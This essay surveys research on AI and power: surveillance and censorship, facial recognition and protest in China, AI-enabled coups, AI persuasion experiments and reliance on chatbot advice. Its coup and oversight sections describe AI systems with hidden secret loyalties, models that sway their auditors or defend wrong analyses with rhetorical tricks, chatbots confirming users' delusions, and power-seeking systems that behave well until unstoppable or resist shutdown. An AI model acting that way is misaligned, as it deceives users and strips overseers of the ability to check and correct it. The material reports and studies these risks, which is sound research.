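Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI cannot solve the problem. A government that lowers the threshold for suspicion punishes more innocent people, and one that raises it misses more opponents. But the table shows that this trade-off shrinks as accuracy improves. False alarms also limit surveillance less than they limit automatic punishment. If an analyst needs an hour to check each flag, 10,000 false alarms would occupy about six people for a year. Scoring everyone again each week could raise that to 300 people, which a police state could still afford. Arresting 10,000 innocent people would do the government far more harm, because each arrest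 gives a family and its friends a grievance.

Repression also makes data less useful for training AI censors. Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem": people who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a model trained on what they write learns little about dissent. Yang tested this by scoring 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that the AI censor became less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been, and that its accuracy dropped further in crises, when people said what they really thought. More data did not easily fix this, though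 data from freer countries helped.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) doubts that foreign data helps much, because the puns and coded slang of Chinese platforms rarely appear on Western ones. Language models have improved greatly since Yang's experiment and may decode slang better, but they would still have trouble recognizing a new form of protest, such as the blank sheets of paper that Chinese demonstrators held up in November 2022.

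Stopping a protest before it starts can take very few people. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, depositors tried to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' Covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling. Without the codes, officials would have needed police at the stations with lists of names. But the public found out that officials had used the codes for more than public health.

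Censorship is the most automated kind of early action. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Even with AI filters screening messages first, human reviewers decide ambiguous cases, and detaining someone still takes police officers.

### What facial recognition did to protest in China

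The best causal evidence comes from China in the 2010s, before today's language models. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. When unrest in a prefecture, the administrative unit below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in one quarter, police purchases of facial recognition there rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next.

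It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but which the police do not control. They asked whether protest-friendly weather produced less unrest in places where police had already bought more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

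unrest = a × AI stock + b × weather + c × (weather × AI stock) + other factors

"AI stock" is the amount of AI the police had bought by the previous quarter. "Weather" is the unrest predicted from local weather conditions and whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. All variables are in standard deviations. In a prefecture with an average AI stock, a one-unit shift towards protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 (b). With one more unit of AI stock, the same shift raised unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less (c = −0.23). Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

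Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other bodies outside public security had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against the explanation that well-run local governments both buy more technology and have fewer protests. The study also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is early evidence of AI replacing some of the people a government needs to control a crowd. Companies whose first police contract followed local unrest had produced about 10 more software products two years later, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

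The main estimate is not very precise: in its simplest version it is statistically significant only by a loose standard, though the evidence is stronger with more controls. The weather was effectively random, but the police's purchases were not, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could still explain part of the result. The unrest data come from news reports about a country that censors news, although the researchers found similar counts in other sources. They also say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

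Their later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), examines exports of the technology through 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by Chinese firms and 215 by American firms. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, and their institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. The study does not show that the purchases caused the decline, since a leader who is dismantling democracy may buy cameras as part of the same effort. How much a country buys is also a poor guide to what happens to its politics. Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI on average, about 18 deals each against 8.5, and the study found no erosion of their elections when they bought from China.

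Protest in China has not disappeared either. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, cite the China Dissent Monitor, whose counts of public dissent kept rising as digital control deepened. This is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, because facial recognition could prevent a quarter of weather-driven unrest in some places while unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution give people elsewhere new reasons to protest. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing dissent, but add that it may also reduce trust in the government and so create some of the discontent it is supposed to control.

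### Deployments in democracies and autocracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six systems from the original idea to current use.

| Country | System | Use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Flock Safety | Cameras that read number plates |
| United Kingdom | Live facial recognition vans | Comparing passers-by with a police watchlist |
| Netherlands | SlimmeCheck | Screening welfare applications |
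| Israel | Lavender | Marking suspected militants as military targets |
| China | Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Combining personal data to flag people in Xinjiang |
| Russia | Sfera | Facial recognition in the Moscow metro |

They found the features that make abuse possible in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the two to differ sharply. Governments reused administrative records for policing and political punishment, the rules had gaps, and the systems recorded traits that identify minorities. Staff often did not follow the procedures for human oversight, so there was little oversight in practice. Security agencies ran some centralised systems without formal oversight, while fragmented systems involved so many organisations that none had to answer for the result.

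The researchers chose six systems with good public documentation, so their findings cannot show how common these problems are. They also did not compare how much harm each system does. A network of number-plate cameras in an American town and the police platform in Xinjiang may share a design flaw but have very different consequences, because the town's residents can sue or vote out the council.

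Indian police took vans with 360-degree cameras and facial recognition to mass youth demonstrations over leaked exam papers, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*, and activists are contesting this in court. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes Russia's Oculus project, which detects and filters forbidden text online and monitors people who share it. The paper also says that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users had drafted promotional material saying that the tool's results could go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. A general-purpose chatbot can now help a small team with work that once required more programmers and analysts.

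Researchers disagree about how much people are still involved in surveillance and enforcement. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists "no human in the loop" among the features that modern surveillance systems share. In Law's account of Chinese censorship, human reviewers make the final decisions. Both could be accurate for different systems, but a reviewer who approves every alert adds little protection.

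### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought openly over who sets the limits on AI surveillance. Anthropic already worked closely with the military. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But he refused to allow unrestricted use. Anthropic objected that the Pentagon's new contract language did almost nothing to prevent mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, Fortune (2026) reported that February. According to the broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal.

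Both sides therefore rejected mass surveillance, but they disagreed about whether a company could write that limit into a contract. The law may offer less protection than Parnell's answer suggests. Ball thinks an administration could at least argue in court that existing law permits every part of his scenario, including the purchase of bulk data.

President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more often used for companies with suspected ties to hostile governments. On August 27, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (ABC News, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later, Anthropic lost a narrower case about a different rule (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain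 risk'*), with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

A supplier's refusal of a contract, like an officer's refusal of an order, only works if nobody else takes their place. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic.

### Three developments that could make coups easier

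All these systems still depend on some people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what could happen if a leader no longer needed those people. They identify three developments that would make it easier for a small group to seize power, even in an established democracy. All three depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. AI was far from that level when they wrote.

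One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which would remove the risk that soldiers or officials refuse an order. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival buys robots in a hurry. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but do not settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots obey an order that soldiers might have refused. The paper does not predict that AI will be blindly obedient by default. It predicts pressure to make AI follow the law, but notes that leaders have real legal authority, that laws conflict, and that governments relax scrutiny in emergencies. A plotter would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI and would no longer have to keep them happy.

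Secret loyalties would remove a different check. A human conspirator has to recruit others, and any of them may talk. An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve an institution while serving someone else, and a few compromised systems could produce an entire workforce with the same hidden aim. Colleagues would see no change in a system's behaviour, because it would have behaved this way from the start. The paper judged that building a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult in 2025. Detection methods will also improve. But the paper warns that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models and training data.

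If many groups had similarly powerful AI, they could stop one another from taking over. Exclusive access to the most powerful systems would weaken that check. The paper predicts that rising costs, faster AI progress and government centralisation will reduce the number of leading developers. Access could also narrow inside each company. Many employees use the strongest models today, partly because their research requires it. Once AI does the research, a few executives or officials could keep the best systems to themselves, and fewer people would know enough to raise the alarm. Such a group could be dangerous even in a country that had not automated its army, because it could use AI to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a more traditional coup.

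Each development makes the others easier. For example, an executive with exclusive access to superior AI could use it to hide a secret loyalty from weaker auditors. The argument rests on scenarios and the history of coups, so it doesn't support any particular estimate of how likely an AI-enabled coup is. It is most convincing on the importance of soldiers' consent, since every successful coup has needed some. Whether armies would field fully autonomous forces without dividing control over them is less certain, because generals and politicians would have a strong interest in preventing a coup against themselves.

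### What AI adds to older repression

Governments controlled their populations long before AI. China built its system of control over decades on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations, and still relies on them. Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept defying it. In January 2026, millions protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

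AI can also mislead the ruler who depends on it. Local officials may suppress alerts to make their district look calm, or inflate them to look vigilant. Companies have reason to exaggerate the accuracy of the surveillance systems they sell. Citizens pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification". All of this distorted reports to earlier dictators, but a ruler may find a precise-looking score easier to trust than a nervous official. The fear of being watched can keep people quiet even when nobody is watching, until a visible failure shows them how much the system misses.

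Dictators have often kept several security services so that no single chief could overthrow them. A second service can also contradict a false report from the first. These protections would weaken if all the services used AI from one supplier. They also help the ruler more than the public, since two competing agencies may both spy on the same protesters.

Courts protect the public more directly, but slowly. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Glukhin, finding that mass facial recognition without strict safeguards violates the right to privacy. Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before, so the judgment is useful mainly as a precedent in countries that still obey the court. Legislatures can ban particular uses in advance, but a ban helps only if the government follows the law and somebody can find out when it does not.

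It is unclear whether AI has made repression cheaper overall. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion, and says nobody knows whether AI has since reduced the cost. AI may so far have changed repression most in countries that never had China's network of human watchers. Carrozza and colleagues think a government moving towards autocracy can now buy much of the machinery of repression ready-made, and that AI helps such governments more than established dictatorships.

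No government has yet bought a substitute for the people who use force. Iran's rulers had cameras in the streets, but they survived because armed men were willing to shoot.

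## Persuasion, manipulation and reliance on AI advice

Soldiers decide whether to shoot partly based on what they believe about the crowd in front of them. Voters, strikers and judges also act on their beliefs, so a ruler who can change what people believe needs less force. Surveillance makes it harder for people to organize a refusal to cooperate, while persuasion could stop them from wanting to refuse.

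People can use AI to influence what others believe. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could quietly steer what millions of users believe. A company or government that did this on purpose would still control the AI, so this kind of persuasion falls under surveillance and manipulation rather than loss of control.

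An AI system could also influence people for its own ends. If a misaligned system persuaded the engineer checking it that a worrying test result was a glitch, that would be a form of loss of control. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that such systems could sway the people who audit them.

People can also come to rely on AI's judgement instead of their own without anyone manipulating them. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer every message from a partner may eventually stop working out what they want to say. If officials and managers relied on AI for their decisions in the same way, this would contribute to gradual disempowerment.

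Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and add that most real cases combine them. A user may be unable to tell which cause is at work. A chatbot might praise a policy because its owner ordered it to, because of a fault in its training, or because the user keeps asking for agreement. The damage can be similar in each case. Influence over belief matters to both routes to disempowerment because elections restrain rulers, and human overseers restrain AI systems, only if the voters and overseers can judge what is going on.

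### How persuasive AI is in a direct conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. Compared with a control group who chatted about a non-political topic, people who talked to a persuasive AI moved about 13 points towards its position, a larger shift than any group of human persuaders achieved.

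| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours using a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

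The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more checkable claims changed minds more. The number of accurate claims predicted success less well than the total number, and participants barely noticed which persuaders made more false claims. A propagandist may therefore lose little by being inaccurate. However, the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so the long, fast replies may also work for some other reason.

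AI could also persuade people to give money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. A small windfall is easy to give away, so AI might be less persuasive when giving requires a real sacrifice.

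In 2025, researchers found that AI could change political views. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed in three experiments with 4,829 people that reading AI-written messages shifted attitudes, even on polarised issues such as an assault weapons ban (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*). Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections. According to the newsletter *When AI Persuades*, more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part. About 1 in 25 of the Americans said they would change their vote after one conversation. In Canada and Poland, where voters were less decided, about 1 in 10 did.

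It is unclear whether persuaders need to know much about their targets. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, likewise expects AI to influence politics mainly through large volumes of plausible information. But according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), most scholars agree that targeting makes messages more persuasive. If Argyle and colleagues are right, mass surveillance is more useful to a government for finding its opponents than for persuading them.

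### When people choose what to talk about

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to discuss or read about a chosen political subject. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service to study what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks before the experiment began.

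For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else had a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, those effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

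Covert persuasion did so little partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it fits conversations about work, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's app, and 40% of the group still never saw a mention. The arguments were also weak when they appeared. People whose conversations offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, but changed their minds no more. The covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in such a conversation, while the open one wrote 212.

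Some users were suspicious of the covert chatbot. They rated it as slightly more biased than the normal one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue harder might persuade more people, but it would also arouse more suspicion.

Chatbots had even fewer chances to influence people about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01%. Still, if half of all voters used a chatbot that shifted their support by 1 percentage point, the overall vote would shift by half a point, which could decide a close election.

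The experiment is good evidence that a company cannot control public opinion just by slipping a few lines into a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a more determined effort, because the researchers used restrained instructions and did not train the models to persuade.

Covert steering can also work much better when people come for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled how often people picked a sponsored book. Everyone wanted a recommendation, so the chatbot could start steering them right away. People probably also care less about which book they get than about economic policy. If people began to ask AI how to vote as readily as they ask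 what to read, the 1-point result would no longer be a good guide.

### How long the effects last and what rivals can do

Most of a conversation's persuasive effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. *When AI Persuades* reports that about half the effect on voters remained after a month.

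A campaign can succeed with a short-lived effect if it reaches people just before an election. A ruler who wants lasting loyalty would have to keep talking to people, and it is unknown whether repetition makes the effect grow. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants every week and saw no sign that it does, but they tested passing remarks, not repeated long conversations.

Outside experiments, persuaders also have rivals, but neither Hackenburg's participants nor Velez's heard a second AI argue the opposite case. *This House Debates AI* comes closer to a real contest. Raters judged both sides in 100 debates between the language model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters, and the model won 51.2% of the debates. Llama was older than the models that beat the elite debaters, so the raters' hearing both sides may not be the only reason the result was so close.

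Rivals can also try to discredit the AI that delivers a message. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics and found it less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Merely labelling a message as AI-generated does not seem to make it less persuasive, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

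Where opponents can speak freely, counter-arguments and warnings could cancel much of what any one persuader gains. A government that silences its opponents would face less of this resistance, which makes AI persuasion more useful to rulers who already censor.

Even open competition might concentrate power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rich campaigns could have the best models. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that many models currently comply with requests to persuade people into harmful beliefs or actions.

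### Influence that nobody ordered

Much less is known about AI systems that persuade people without being instructed to. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the consultants challenged an AI-generated analysis, the models defended it with more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering it, even when it was wrong.

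This weakens human review, because a checker who raises a doubt may get a more convincing defence of the same mistake. The behaviour does not show that the models had goals of their own, since training that rewards confident answers could also produce it. The consultant could approve a wrong analysis either way.

Reliance on AI advice is easier to observe. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the gradual disempowerment paper.

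The study uses "disempowerment" in a more personal sense than that paper. People are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The study's example is a plan to clear a forest. An AI system might wrongly convince someone that the land is scrub, pressure them into putting the economy above wildlife, or draft a public comment that does not express their view. That person can still vote and write to the council, so they have not lost power in the broader sense. Losing a skill counts as situational disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values.

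A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "potential", meaning whether a conversation could have distorted the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot would be severe.

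| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually taken an action against their own values | 0.018% |
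| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, society and culture, or health | About 5% each |
| The same, software development | Under 1% |

Low rates can still affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations daily. In some of the worst cases, Claude told users that their theories about being stalked or spied on were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some users later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

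Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Their share of the rated conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Companies use human feedback to train their models, so a company that trains for approval could make its chatbot more flattering without meaning to.

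The true rates could be higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice ruined a relationship, and the filter missed about 10% of relevant conversations. They could also be lower, because one Claude model was judging the work of others and may have made mistakes. Its ratings were within one level of the human ones over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for most of the 0.076%. The researchers also had no comparison group, and some of Claude's users might otherwise have taken bad advice from friends, horoscopes or television.

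Sharma and colleagues see competition as the link between their findings and gradual disempowerment. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. For example, a newspaper's reporters might let AI choose the angle and wording of every story, until the paper no longer reflects what they think is important. If it is faster and cheaper to produce, it could still drive out papers whose reporters make those choices themselves. Important work would then drift away from human values while people were still nominally doing it. Sharma and colleagues regard the scenario in Kulveit and colleagues' paper as more permanent, because people with no role in institutions also lose the means of acting on their values.

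Their data give this argument little support so far. The highest rates came from conversations about relationships, where competition between firms hardly matters, and some of the lowest came from software development, which made up about 40% of use. But the measure might miss part of the problem in the workplace because it counts only value-laden decisions. It may not count a programmer who accepts every technical choice an AI system makes, even if those choices affect the product's users. The argument also requires that teams that defer to AI outperform those that don't, which the study did not test.

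### Why culture has needed living people

Kulveit and colleagues make a larger claim about culture, by which they mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. In their view, ideas compete to spread, somewhat as organisms do. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and money do, and others spread by force or because people have weaknesses that make them susceptible. Both kinds have always needed people to remember them and pass them on, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian group that required celibacy, almost died out once they could no longer attract enough converts.

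This limit is loose. It did not prevent religious wars or genocide, and a harmful idea can last for centuries if it leaves enough people alive and productive to support it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was always imperfect, but argue that the worst ideologies have tended to destroy their own support before doing all the harm they could have.

AI could remove the limit by taking over the work of spreading ideas. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on ideas among themselves, an ideology could keep spreading after it had impoverished or killed its human followers. Ideas might also spread because AI systems reproduce them easily, whether or not people benefit.

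An early example in the paper is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people were mostly responsible for its fame. It therefore shows a pattern passing from one model to another, but not culture surviving without people.

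Culture could also change too fast for people to adapt. Societies took years to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, but AI could produce and test new forms of manipulation much more quickly.

Here too, people could lose influence in relative or absolute terms. In the relative case, human art and traditions might flourish while most people experience culture through AI systems that choose it, explain it and increasingly make it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences but little influence within modern states. In the absolute case, people could no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them, or would be used in ideological conflicts they could not follow.

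Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people might not notice losing control over culture. Workers know when they have lost a job, but culture shapes what people want, so this loss could feel like an ordinary change of taste. Sahoo expects AI to replace people as makers of culture, judges of what deserves to spread, and companions with whom others form their views. The argument is hard to test, because public contentment would count as evidence for it.

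Today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations and chip factories and to pay for their services, so a culture that destroyed its human followers would soon destroy the machines that spread it. AI-made culture could become fully independent of human survival only if AI had also taken over most of the economy.

### AI music on Deezer

Music offers an early test of whether AI-made culture displaces human-made culture. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reported in April that uploads of AI-generated tracks to the streaming service Deezer had risen from 10,000 a day to about 75,000 in just over a year. In June, they exceeded half of a day's uploads for the first time, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). In October, Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reported nearly 90,000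 a day, and more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks attract only 1–3% of streams.

Even that overstates how much people listen to them. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, as when software plays a track repeatedly to collect royalties. If the same share applies now, genuine listening to AI tracks is only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The fraud still depends on people, although machines making and playing much of this music looks a little like a culture that no longer needs them. It pays only because human subscribers put money into the system, and Deezer withholds royalties when it detects fake streams.

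Low listening does not prove that people dislike AI music. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and edited playlists. In *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), the company credits its own measures for the low figure. The Star reported that AI bands draw millions of streams on Spotify without telling listeners how they make their music. In a blind test for Deezer in 2025, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from a human one.

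Many listeners also underestimate how much AI music they have. In a survey that Deezer (2026) published with the pollster Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But about 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one such track. If the two groups are alike, at least 31% of listeners have AI music without knowing it. The 57% includes anyone with even one track, so it is weak evidence of what people mostly listen to.

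These figures support part of Sahoo's argument. AI now produces a large share of new music, and many people don't notice when they hear it. But producing music is not enough to make it popular. A service's recommendations can matter more than what people upload, and Deezer decided not to recommend AI tracks. Its customers seem to want some such control, since 80% of people surveyed said services should label AI music. A service that earned more from AI tracks than from human musicians would have a reason to recommend them, and few of its listeners could hear the difference.

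## AI systems acting beyond human oversight

Deezer can keep AI music out of its recommendations because its software still follows staff instructions. People could lose this kind of control over AI systems in three ways. A system might seek power against its operators' wishes, for instance by resisting being switched off. It might pursue an assigned task recklessly and break the limits set for it. Or it might run exactly as intended while its human supervisors approve decisions they cannot check.

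Most writing about AI takeover concerns power-seeking, but the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 look more like recklessness. The problem of people approving AI actions without really checking them gets less attention, although it can arise even when the AI has no faults.

### Why an AI system might seek power

Bales sets out the standard argument for expecting AI systems to gain power, mainly so that he can ask what would follow if it were right. It has roughly these premises:

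1. AI systems become more capable than people in many fields, and there are a great many of them. Progress may speed up because AI helps to build better AI and because profits pay for more research.
2. People give these systems important roles in the economy and the armed forces.
3. Some of the systems have goals and choose actions that further them. Developers may want this, because they can then point a system at whatever they need done, or it may emerge from training without anyone planning it.
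4. Because resources help with almost any goal, and more of them usually helps more, many of these systems will try to gain power and may not stop at a modest amount.
5. Nobody can yet reliably give a system goals that include respect for people.
6. The systems succeed, perhaps by working together.

An AI system does not have to be hostile to act beyond human oversight. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that gaining resources or continuing to operate can help a system complete a task, even if it values neither for its own sake. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, so a capable AI will not necessarily seek power.

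Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *The Problem* that AI far more capable than people is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". They expect human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. They also doubt that AI would stay near the human level for long. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

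People could stop an AI system from escaping their control at several points. Developers could change the training when unwanted goals appear, keep a system they distrust away from money and weapons, or switch it off at the first sign of trouble. But a capable system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for capable systems, which most need testing.

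Critics have disputed almost every premise. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on AI, called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterously ridiculous". Some philosophers argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, or that a system cannot have goals without a body and a place in social life. Bales thinks neither argument settles the matter. He also lists several ways the later premises could fail, but does not pursue them. Training might give systems firm limits on the means they use, just as some people refuse to steal however useful the money would be. Language models might make it easier to specify good goals, and companies might decline to deploy systems that disregard people. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

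Doubts about capability are less convincing now than when Bales wrote in 2024. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research by July 2026. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

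AI agents' unreliability may offer some protection for now. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that their abilities far exceed their reliability, which makes a sudden takeover unlikely, but does not expect the gap to last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) similarly describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones.

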